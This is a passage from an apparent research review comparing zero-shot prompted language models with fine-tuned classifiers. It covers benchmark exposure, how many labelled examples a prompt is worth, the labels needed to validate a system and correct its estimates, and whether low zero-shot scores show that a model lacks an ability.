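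Practice with the format seems to matter more here than leaked questions. When the researchers scored ARC and HellaSwag by the probability of each answer's full text, without listing the options, newer models had no significant lead. The lead appeared only when the same questions were multiple choice. On MMLU, it disappeared when the researchers dropped the multiple-choice format. The results of *Test of Time* are a reason for caution, since a change of format can hide exposure. But practice on other questions also removed the newer models' lead, which should not have happened if they had known the answers to particular questions.

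Part of the improvement between generations of prompted models may therefore come from training on tests of the same form. This explanation is less plausible for the rising scores on Visa's card transactions, because they are not a public benchmark.

The same preparation also makes different benchmarks rank models more similarly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 open models with up to 14 billion weights on each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it.

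Fine-tuning itself could have produced this agreement. To check, they measured how well each model, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had. Among instruction-trained models, τ was only 0.51.

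Train-before-test measures a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after training on the task. That is useful to a bank choosing a model to fine-tune. It does not measure zero-shot use, because every model has learned from labelled examples before the test. A bank that plans only to write a prompt needs the score of the model as released. The method also requires access to fine-tuning, which some commercial providers do not easily allow.

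### Preparation with one labelled example

Many tests have no training set, so *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training starts with a single labelled example, which teaches the model the expected form of the answer. The model then answers each test question 32 times without access to the correct answers. The method treats the most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the replies that match it.

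Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the original by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost disappeared after all the models had received the same preparation. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model and kept its lead. The preparation also made two mathematics tests rank models more similarly, raising the correlation from 0.58 to 0.91.

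On a test that has no training set and asks models to diagnose patients from their records, Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9% to 42.3%. Its first score was below what guessing would score, so the model's unfamiliarity with the task must have hidden some of what it could do. The labelled example was essential in this test, because without it a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies. Answers that all agree earn the full reward even when they are wrong.

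Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. Their evidence supports this only in part. The 27-point gap uses scores from the original papers, whose prompts and scoring may have differed. The base version of a Llama model scored 0.6% on one of the mathematics tests as published and 40.5% after preparation, which suggests that the low score came more from answers the scoring couldn't read than from weak mathematics. Rewarding the most common answer can also raise accuracy by making a model give that answer more often, which would help an inconsistent model even if it was already familiar with the format. Memorising the test questions is a less likely explanation, because when they trained on half of a test, accuracy on the other half was almost the same.

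Although this method uses only one label, it changes the model's weights, as the supervised method does, so the result is not a zero-shot score.

### Which way exposure biases the comparison

Suppose exposure adds *e_p* points to the prompted model's score and *e_f* points to the fine-tuned model's. Then

prompted model's measured lead = its lead without exposure + *e_p* − *e_f*.

If only the prompted model has seen the task, its measured lead is too high. That makes a win weaker evidence, since exposure may have produced it, and a loss stronger evidence, since the model lost despite its advantage. For instance, exposure worth a single point would be enough to produce Flan-T5's narrow win on hateful tweets. Across all the datasets Flan-T5 trailed RoBERTa-large, and if its instruction training helped it at all, the true gap was wider.

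The rule holds only if exposure raises scores, which it usually but not always does. Between two early versions of GPT-3, accuracy rose on the older datasets and fell on the newer ones, and Li and Flanigan take this as a sign that the instruction training suited the older tasks. A model that has learned one dataset's definition of "neutral" might likewise do worse on a dataset that defines it differently. A model can also lose because of a poor prompt or an unreadable answer, whatever it saw in training.

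The fine-tuned model's pretraining text can also contain test items. In the comparison by El Assadi and colleagues, the leading embedding models had already trained on data that overlapped the test domains and labels. Palavalli and colleagues measured the effect of training on test items by continuing GPT-2 Large's pretraining on a test set, then fine-tuning it normally on a separate training set. On summarisation, this usually gave better scores than fine-tuning alone. But continued pretraining on other examples of the same task helped about as much, so most of the gain seems to have come from extra training on the task rather than from the test items themselves.

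Earlier training on the task probably adds less to a model that is then fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the newer models, which had apparently had more of this training, gained less from fine-tuning. If so, exposure would favour the prompted model on balance, and the rule about wins and losses would still hold. But if the fine-tuned model gets only a few labelled examples, or starts from an embedding model already trained on similar ones, *e_f* could be as large as *e_p* or larger. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much either SFR-2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had already been trained on the task, so SFR-2's five-point lead on Banking77 may be too small or too large.

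## Can prompting replace labelled data?

A bank setting a labelling budget needs to know how many labelled messages a fine-tuned model would need before it outperformed the prompted one. People usually ask whether prompting can replace labelled data, but a yes or no would not give the bank this number. If the break-even point is 40 labels, prompting saves very little work, but if it is 4,000, prompting may determine whether the project goes ahead.

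### How many labels is a prompt worth?

The idea of measuring a prompt's value in labelled examples goes back to *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021). They trained two versions of RoBERTa-large. The first gave its answer through a new classifier on top of the network. For the second, a template turned each item into a text with a blank, which the network filled with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on increasing numbers of labelled examples and plotted accuracy against that number. At any accuracy that both versions reach, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of examples the prompt saves.

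Averaged over those accuracies, the prompt reduced the number of labelled examples needed by about 3,500 on MNLI, 750 on BoolQ and 280 on RTE. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the model needed 424 more examples with the prompt than without it.

Le Scao and Rush fine-tuned the model in both conditions, so these numbers do not measure zero-shot prompting. In a control experiment, they replaced answer words like "yes" and "no" with random first names, so the model had to learn from the examples which name stood for which answer. On MNLI, this version kept almost all of the advantage (about 3,350 examples). Most of the advantage therefore came from the fill-in-the-blank layout, which helps a model that is learning from labels anyway, and little came from the meaning of the answer words.

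### Two break-even points

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labels a fine-tuned model needs to overtake one whose weights stay fixed. They used eight English datasets and fine-tuned the base versions of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) on training sets that grew from ten examples to all the available ones. The prompted models were Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and GPT-4o-mini. The newest, GPT-4o-mini, dates from July 2024, so the results describe models more than two years old.

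They repeated each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and the others 20 times (10 for GPT-4o-mini). Each repeat drew a new split of the data and a new set of labelled examples, as well as new random choices in training. This gave every method a mean macro F1 and a standard deviation, from which they defined two break-even points:

- On average performance: the smallest training set at which the fine-tuned model's mean exceeds the prompted model's mean.
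- After allowing for variance: the smallest training set at which the fine-tuned model's mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation.

At the break-even point for average performance, a single fine-tuned run beats a single prompted run only about half the time. At the stricter break-even point, which allows for variance, the fine-tuned run still loses in roughly 8% to 16% of cases, assuming independent and normally distributed scores.

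The table gives the number of labels fine-tuning needs, using the best model for each method:

| Dataset | Classes | To beat zero-shot prompting, on average | To beat it after allowing for variance | To beat few-shot prompting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 |
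| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| AG News (topic) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 |
| SNIPS (intent) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| DBPedia (topic) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 |

A prompt saves 40 labels on AG News, 350 on SST2 and 4,250 on BoolQ. For a user who wants to be fairly sure of a better result, it saves 60, 900 and 6,000. The number of labels saved therefore varies by a factor of 100 or more within one study.

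The figure of 100 labels in the title of Pecher and colleagues' paper summarises results over all the models, including the weaker prompted ones. The eight label counts for beating zero-shot prompting on average have a mean of 680 and a median of 195, and none is close to 100. A team planning a project would learn more from the task in the table most similar to its own than from any average.

The allowance for variance does not cover the wording of the prompt. Pecher and colleagues refined one prompt on Mistral-7B and used it for all the models. A better prompt for GPT-4o-mini would raise both the score that fine-tuning has to beat and the break-even point. They also could not rule out that the prompted models had been trained on these public datasets, which would have the same effect.

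Few-shot prompting scored higher than zero-shot prompting but varied more, mostly because of which examples were in the prompt. On SNIPS, fine-tuning needed only 50 labels to beat few-shot prompting on average, but even 15,000 labels were not enough after allowing for variance.

### Newer prompted models

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) repeated the exercise with a stronger prompted model, Jev, the commercial decision model from September 2026. They fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large and the generative model Qwen3.5-4B on training sets of different sizes. They count a trained model as having overtaken Jev once the whole 95% interval for its lead is above zero. The interval accounts for both the choice of test items and the variation between training runs.

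| Dataset | Classes | Macro F1, Jev without labels | Macro F1, encoder with all labels | Labels for the encoder to overtake Jev | Labels for Qwen3.5-4B to overtake Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial news sentiment | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
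| HWU64 (intent) | 64 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (intent) | 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | not reached | 500–2,500, barely |

TREC appears in both studies. The 2024 encoder needed 30 labels to overtake, on average, the best prompted model of that year, while the 2026 encoder needed about 765 to overtake Jev on average. The 2026 encoder is larger and would normally need fewer labels, so the increase is probably due to Jev being better at the task than the earlier prompted model. Some of that advantage may come from TREC questions in Jev's training data, which are not public. Nimble-9B, another decision model, improved from 0.87 to 0.96 on TREC when its developers added public TREC questions to its training data.

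The two studies disagree about how the number of classes affects the need for labels. In the results of Pecher and colleagues, tasks with two classes need the most labels, while in those of Iqbal and colleagues the need rises with the number of classes. In the newer results, a better guide to the break-even point is the encoder's lead when it has every label. That lead is 19 points on hate speech, 12 on financial news, 5 on TREC, 3 on HWU64 and almost nothing on CLINC150, and the break-even point rises in exactly that order. A high break-even point can therefore mean that labels add little, as on CLINC150, where about 15,000 labels put the encoder only 0.4 points ahead of Jev.

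The two intent datasets were easier than a bank's real task because every system chose among only 18 to 22 intents that always included the right one. When Iqbal and colleagues had a simple classifier pick the group of intents first, it picked the wrong group for 6% to 7% of messages, and every system's accuracy fell by five to six points.

The break-even point also depends on which model is fine-tuned. With 100 labels on CLINC150, at least 50 of the 150 intents have no training example. The encoder scored 76 points below Jev, but Qwen3.5-4B, which can use the intents' names, scored only 2.6 points below. Similarly, Pecher and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models fine-tuned on ten examples scored nearly as well as they did with the full training set. For a bank that can fine-tune a generative model, prompting saves fewer labels than the encoder results suggest.

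The number of labelled examples a fine-tuned model needs to pull ahead varies just as much outside classification. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compares an OpenAI model with a fine-tuned multilingual encoder at finding personal information in text. The encoder overtook the OpenAI model with 100 labelled examples in French, German and Spanish, about 500 in English and about 1,000 in medical texts. In the medical texts, the encoder's lead stayed around one point however many labelled examples it had.

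### Tables instead of texts

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (May 2026) examines the same question for rows of a table, using a benchmark called TabLens. The researchers gave five language models a description of each task but no labelled rows. They compared these models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialised model pretrained on synthetic tables, which received 16 labelled rows per dataset. Of the 32 datasets, 24 are established benchmarks and eight were released after October 2024, too late for most of the language models to have trained on them.

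Across all 32 datasets, the best language models came within 0.04 of TabPFN's ROC-AUC of 0.75. On the 24 established datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.73, between TabPFN's scores with eight labelled rows (0.72) and 16 (0.77). TabPFN therefore needed between 8 and 16 labels to match the prompt, and it reached 0.85 with 64. This supports the researchers' statement that zero-shot prompting can save "up to approximately 16" labels, but that is a very small saving for most organisations.

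TabPFN and the language models all scored lower on the eight newer datasets, which suggests that these datasets are harder, not that the language models had memorised the older ones. However, the paper gives two sets of averages for TabPFN. In one, its score fell slightly more than GPT-4o-mini's on the newer datasets, and in the other it fell less. GLM-4.7 Flash, the most recent of the language models, may also have been trained on the newer datasets.

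The researchers propose a threshold for predicting when prompting will work, based on how many dimensions are needed to describe the variation in the table. On 35 artificial datasets, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 as this number rose from about 5 to 32. But the tables were randomly generated, so they had no subject matter for a language model to know about, and even 0.61 is close to guessing. The threshold may not apply to tables about patients or loans.

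Language models did much better when the tables contained free text, such as product reviews. Given only the text columns of eight industrial datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.69 without labels, and TabPFN scored 0.54 with 16 labelled rows. TabPFN is a weak baseline here because it is built for numbers and categories. A text encoder trained on the same 16 rows would have been a fairer comparison.

### Four uses of labels

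A break-even point counts only the labels used for training. A project may need labels for three other purposes, and prompting does not save them all:

| Use | What the labels are for | Does prompting save them? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model where the categories' boundaries lie | Yes, up to the break-even point |
| Choosing | Picking the best prompt, model or settings | Only if the user accepts an untested prompt |
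| Validation | Finding out how often the finished system is wrong | No |
| Correcting estimates | Removing the effect of the system's errors from a percentage or a comparison | Some of them, if the system is accurate enough |

### Labels spent on choosing a prompt

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how much a prompted model's score depends on the labels used to choose its prompt. They tested nine models, from a small GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on tasks such as completing "The birthplace of Dante was", with five labelled examples and about 12 candidate prompts per task.

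The researchers chose among the prompts in two ways. The first used only the five examples. They left out each example in turn, put the other four in the prompt, and measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer for the one left out. The second used a large set of held-out labels, as earlier studies had done. Prompts chosen with the five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than those chosen with the large set. For most model sizes they beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and in about a quarter of cases they were some 13 points worse. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

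Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated what models can do with a few examples. They are right that it was an overestimate, but their figure of 5 to 7 points for the best prompt's lead is probably too high. They picked that prompt by its score on the test items themselves, so part of its lead was luck and would disappear on new items. The models are also from 2019 and 2020, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

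"Zero-shot" results can involve even more hidden labels. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, became known for its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Perez and colleagues found from the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned its prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone added about 5% to accuracy.

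Labels can also enter through the scoring. TabLens replaced any ROC-AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value, on the grounds that a user could reverse a consistently backwards ranking. But a user without labels would not know that the ranking needed reversing. The rule favours the zero-shot models wherever they would otherwise score below 0.5.

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every label that influenced any decision. By that rule, Šuppa and Kopčan's optimised questions required 876 to 1,500 labels, including the 500 used for training.

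The rule also applies to fine-tuning. Iqbal and colleagues chose each encoder's settings on a separate set of 498 to 2,994 labelled items, even when its official budget was 100 labels. They then repeated the experiment using a fifth of each budget to choose the settings. The ranges in which the encoder overtook Jev did not change, but its macro F1 on financial news with 100 labels fell from 64 to 51. Qwen3.5-4B no longer overtook Jev on CLINC150.

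A user can avoid these labels by writing one sensible prompt and keeping it. The user can then expect the performance of an average prompt rather than the best one, and has no way to measure the difference.

### Labels for checking the system

The number of labels needed to check a system does not depend on how the system was built. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points either way, with 95% confidence, a bank needs

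n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

labelled messages. On a task like AG News, where 40 training labels are enough to match the prompt, the bank would need 424 labels with fine-tuning and 384 with prompting, a saving of 9%. On a task like BoolQ the totals would be 4,634 and 384, a saving of 92%. So the easier a task is to learn from examples, the less it matters that a prompt needs none.

A model's stated confidence cannot replace these labels. On the hate-speech dataset, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of the posts. If that confidence were accurate, at least 90% of those answers would have been right, but only 67.4% were.

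A model's confidence is still useful once some labels are available to show how it relates to accuracy. On six test sets where Jev had fallen short of the published accuracy, Šuppa and Kopčan used half of the labelled items to set a confidence threshold and left out answers below it. On three of the sets, Jev then usually reached the published accuracy on the other half of the items while answering 41% to 87% of them. No threshold worked on the other three sets, which involve 737 techniques for attacking computer systems.

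The check also has to be repeated when the mix of messages changes. Iqbal and colleagues simulated such changes by resampling the test sets. On average, the error rate among Jev's confident answers barely changed, but one simulated shift raised it by 22 points on hate speech.

### When the labels feed a research result

Social scientists often label texts to compare groups, for example to find out whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A wrong conclusion about the parties matters much more to them than a wrong label on one text. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann and colleagues measured how often prompted models lead to wrong conclusions about groups. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 annotation tasks, using up to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups.

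They tested every hypothesis twice, once with the human labels and once with the model's, using a logistic regression and the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They treated the result from the human labels as correct and counted these errors:

- Type I: the model's labels show a significant difference, but the human labels do not.
- Type II: the human labels show a significant difference, but the model's labels do not.
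- Type S: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- Type M: both show a difference in the same direction, but of a different size.

The Type I rate is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference. The Type II and Type S rates are shares of those for which they do. The overall risk averages the two groups and leaves out Type M:

risk = (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2.

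| Source of labels | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Labels chosen at random | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The smallest model was hardly more useful than random labels. GPT-4o was much better but still led to the wrong conclusion in almost a third of cases. Even when its labels revealed a real difference, the estimated size was off by 41% on average. The risk of a wrong conclusion also depended on the task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. GPT-4o was one of the best models in the study but is now old, so the rates for current models may be lower.

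### How accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

Some tasks had risks above 50% despite F1 scores above 0.93. These scores are weighted by class size, so a model can score well by getting a large, easy class right. More importantly, F1 summarises how many errors a model makes without showing which cases it gets wrong.

In a hypothetical study, a researcher uses a model to compare how often two newspapers use sarcasm. The sample has 500 articles from each newspaper, of which 50 (10%) are sarcastic. The model labels every article from newspaper A correctly. In newspaper B it finds all 50 sarcastic articles but also marks 30 sincere ones, because B's ordinary style is full of exaggeration. The model is right about 970 of the 1,000 articles, and its weighted F1 is 0.97. But it labels 10% of A's articles and 16% of B's as sarcastic, so the researcher wrongly concludes that B uses sarcasm more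 often, and a p-value of about 0.005 makes that conclusion look well supported.

If the 30 errors had been spread evenly over the two newspapers, both would have shown 13% and the conclusion would have been right. Adding more articles would leave the false difference at 6 points and shrink its p-value. Baumann and colleagues found signs of this kind of bias in real data. For several models and tasks, the model's errors led to more wrong conclusions than the same number of random errors would have.

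Three features of the study may make the risk look higher than in ordinary research. First, it counts an error if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, although the two results hardly differ. Type I errors were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70%, but they also occurred far from the threshold. Second, about half of the comparisons split the texts by a keyword, such as "economy", which was in the model's input and could affect its labels. Third, some datasets were small, the smallest having 150 texts. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the labelling easier.

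Good prompts did little to prevent errors. Baumann and colleagues tried to predict errors from the task, the model, its F1 score, the prompt and how close the result was to the significance threshold. Together, these factors explained only 15% of the variation, and the style of the prompt contributed less than a hundredth of that. Errors were also no less common on tasks where human annotators agreed more.

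### Labels for correcting an estimate

A researcher can remove this bias by labelling a random sample of the texts by hand. The simplest correction for a percentage is

corrected share = model's share over all texts + average of (human label − model label) over the sample,

where a label is 1 if the text belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. In newspaper B, the model's share is 16%. In a random sample of 100 articles, it would wrongly mark about six, so the correction is −6 points and the result is the true 10%.

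The correction adds uncertainty, because another sample might contain four errors or eight. If B has a large archive, the standard error of the corrected share is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 100), or 2.4 points. With the 100 human labels alone, it would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points. Matching the corrected result without the model would take about 160 human labels, so the model saves about 60. If the model wrongly marked only 1% of the articles, the corrected estimate from 100 human labels would be as precise as an estimate from about 900 human labels alone.

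A less accurate model can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. If it wrongly marked 12% of B's articles, the corrected share would have a larger standard error, 3.2 points. For a category that covers only a tenth of the texts, a model therefore has to classify more than 90% of all the texts correctly before it saves any labels.

This may help explain why correction did not do better in the tests by Baumann and colleagues. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels gave a Type I error rate of 30% to 38%. Two published correction methods lowered it, one of them to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But they missed many more real differences, raising the combined rate of Type II and Type S errors by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

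The comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because the 1,000 labels could make up as much as 70% of those used to define the right answer. When there were very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk. A researcher who can afford 1,000 labels should still compare the result from those labels alone with the corrected result before relying on a prompted model for the rest.

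## Can a low zero-shot score show that a model lacks an ability?

A bank can choose between two systems without knowing why one of them scores lower. Researchers usually want to know why, and some take a low zero-shot score as a sign that the model cannot do the task. Written out in full, the argument has several steps:

1. The prompted model scored below the fine-tuned one.
2. It therefore did the task badly.
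3. It would also have done badly with a better prompt or more room to reason.
4. A model with the ability would have given the same labels as the annotators.
5. The model therefore lacks the ability.

Many comparisons do not even support the second step. On Banking77, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored five points below the best embedding classifier, but it picked the right intent for 85% of the messages, while guessing would be right for about one in 77. To show that a model lacks an ability, its score must be close to guessing, at least on the items that require the ability. A model that sorts plain reviews correctly but gets every sarcastic one wrong may be unable to recognise sarcasm, even if its average is high.

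The third and fourth steps are harder to check, because they concern what the model would have done under other conditions.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction for language in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms without assuming a human mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a student who has learned the material fails an exam through nerves, or one who hasn't passes by cheating.

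What a language model has learned and how it responds to a prompt can differ even on a single question about grammar. To test whether a model has learned that "the keys" takes a plural verb, a researcher can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the phrase in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities. If prompting perfectly revealed the model's next-word predictions, both methods would give the same results.

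*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with reading a model's probabilities directly, using three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible sentence ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), and recognise the better of two sentences that differed in a grammatical detail. Reading the probabilities directly generally gave results as good as prompting or better. The less a prompt resembled next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that failure under such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model has not learned a rule of grammar.

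The models they tested are old, and researchers often cannot repeat the check on new ones. For example, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* reports that GPT-6 Luna's interface returns only the probability of the answer the model chose.

Hu and Levy wrote partly in response to researchers who had drawn strong conclusions from models' answers to prompts. Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge whether sentences were grammatical and reported "a critical lack of understanding". Katzir asked ChatGPT which of two English sentences was better formed and argued that large language models are "poor theories of human linguistic cognition".

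Hu and Levy's results weaken the evidence for Katzir's view but do not refute that view. People can usually say which of two sentences sounds right, so a theory of human language has to account for that judgement as well as for the choice of the next word. A sentence's probability depends partly on how common its words are, so it is not a pure measure of grammar either. Most importantly, Katzir's conclusion is about whether these models explain human language, and a model could get every verb ending right and still be a poor theory of how people do it.

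A bad answer from ChatGPT is not enough to show that it has not learned the difference. That conclusion also requires evidence that the question was a good way to test whether it had.

### Bad scores need checking too

Researchers tend to check surprisingly high scores for leaked answers or shortcuts, but they often accept low scores at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which lower the score without being part of the ability under test. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factors.

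A model may score low because a test also requires a skill other than the one being studied. In one dispute, models solved puzzles that required them to work out how one string of letters had changed and apply the same change to another, but they did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which the models did poorly without tools.

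A model may also score low because it has too little computation available for each answer. An experimental model that can repeat its internal computation was tested on a question about someone who made lamps from glow sticks and jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. Asked what was too big, the model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, with the same weights throughout.

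Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Small networks that have learned a general method for a kind of addition can still give wrong answers, because answers memorised earlier in training interfere with that method until further training removes the memorised answers.

Comparing language models with people can be misleading when the two get unequal instructions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few solved examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

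In most classification comparisons, the prompted model gets less instruction than the annotators whose labels define the right answers. The annotators often worked from a manual, while the model may receive only the category names.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a genuine auxiliary factor must lower the score and be separate from the ability in question. This is their answer to the objection that a defender of a model can excuse every failure by blaming one more auxiliary factor. Researchers can test whether a factor lowers the score by removing it, but whether it is separate from the ability is sometimes a matter of definition. For example, people also have to keep track of positions when they use a shuffled alphabet, so more testing cannot settle whether counting is part of this kind of reasoning.

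### What fine-tuning can add

When fine-tuning raises a model's score a great deal, as it did for GPT-4o and the Llama models, the model may have learned a new skill. But the labelled examples also contain the annotators' conventions, the frequency of each class and the expected form of the answer. Different tests can separate these:

| What the examples may have added | Test | Result if it explains the gap |
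|---|---|---|
| Annotators' conventions | Put the annotation guidelines in the prompt | The prompted score rises |
| Conventions or other features of one dataset | Test the fine-tuned model on data from another source | Most of its gain disappears |
| Class frequencies | Give every class equal weight in training and testing | The fine-tuned model's lead shrinks |
| Output format | Read the label from the model's probabilities, or allow only valid labels | The prompted score rises |
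| A new skill | Apply all of the tests above | Much of the gain remains, including on other datasets |

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) compares a minimal prompt with one that includes the human annotators' guidelines, using three biomedical datasets. The model had to mark the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts, and a mark counted only if its boundaries and type exactly matched the annotators'. On the NCBI Disease dataset, the guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73. On BC5CDR, they raised it only from 0.80 to 0.85.

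The difference between the datasets fits Kim and colleagues' explanation that the model lacked knowledge of the labelling conventions rather than medical knowledge. BC5CDR covers chemicals and diseases, while NCBI Disease divides disease mentions into types, including one for combined phrases such as "breast and ovarian cancer" and another for disease names that modify another noun. A doctor who had not read the guidelines would probably get many of these wrong too. GPT-5 could recognise diseases despite its score of 0.46.

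Even after Kim and colleagues also had the models revise the guidelines based on their own errors on ten documents, GPT-5 scored only 0.76 on NCBI Disease. Specialised trained systems have reached about 0.92 on the dataset's official test set, although that set contains different documents.

Following guidelines also takes computation. With the guidelines in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on NCBI Disease rose from 0.48 to 0.63 when its reasoning budget went from the minimum to the maximum.

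Weaker models may do worse with more guidance. Münker, Kugler and Rettinger (2025), in *Zero-shot prompt-based classification*, sorted German tweets into five political topics, using models they had selected in May 2023. Adding a shortened annotation handbook to the prompt raised the average accuracy of Flan-T5 from 0.69 to 0.77 but lowered that of mT0 from 0.57 to 0.35. On tweets about democracy, mT0 fell from 0.76 to 0.03. The handbook cannot have removed mT0's ability to recognise such tweets, so the long prompt must have disrupted its answers. It may have changed only their form, since Münker and colleagues counted only exact matches with a label.

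If adding guidelines to the prompt raises the score, missing conventions probably explain part of the gap, but if the score doesn't rise, the cause is still open. The guidelines themselves may be defective. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) found two defects in a codebook for classifying events by examining Llama 3.3 70B's zero-shot errors in the category "Other". Sometimes the guidelines aren't available. Most of the studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* replicated had not published their codebooks, so GPT-5.5 drafted substitutes from the articles.

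### Does the gain carry over to other data?

If fine-tuning teaches a general skill, the model should also improve on other datasets for the same task. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* tested this with two encoders that already had some training in recognising emotions. Its researchers fine-tuned each encoder on one dataset of social-media posts at a time, then tested it on all of them. The table gives the average macro F1:

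| Encoder | No further training | Fine-tuned on a different dataset | Fine-tuned on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai (10 test sets) | 0.525 | 0.553 | 0.717 |
| XLM-EMO (8 test sets) | 0.616 | 0.596 | 0.690 |

Fine-tuning raised the tabularisai encoder's score by 19 points on the dataset it was fine-tuned on, but by only 3 on the others. XLM-EMO gained 7 points on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and lost 2 on the others. So most of what the encoders learned from fine-tuning applied only to that dataset.

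The three best zero-shot systems scored about one point below encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset they were tested on. They scored 15 points above tabularisai and 8 above XLM-EMO when those encoders had been trained on a different dataset, though the lead over XLM-EMO may not hold on new datasets. Still, a researcher who saw only the one-point gap and concluded that the encoders were better at recognising emotions would have ranked the systems wrongly for most other data.

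The datasets also differ in language and platform, so conventions alone do not explain these losses. But the best training data for a test set often came from the same collection in another language, such as French Facebook posts for German ones. This suggests that source and annotation mattered more than language.

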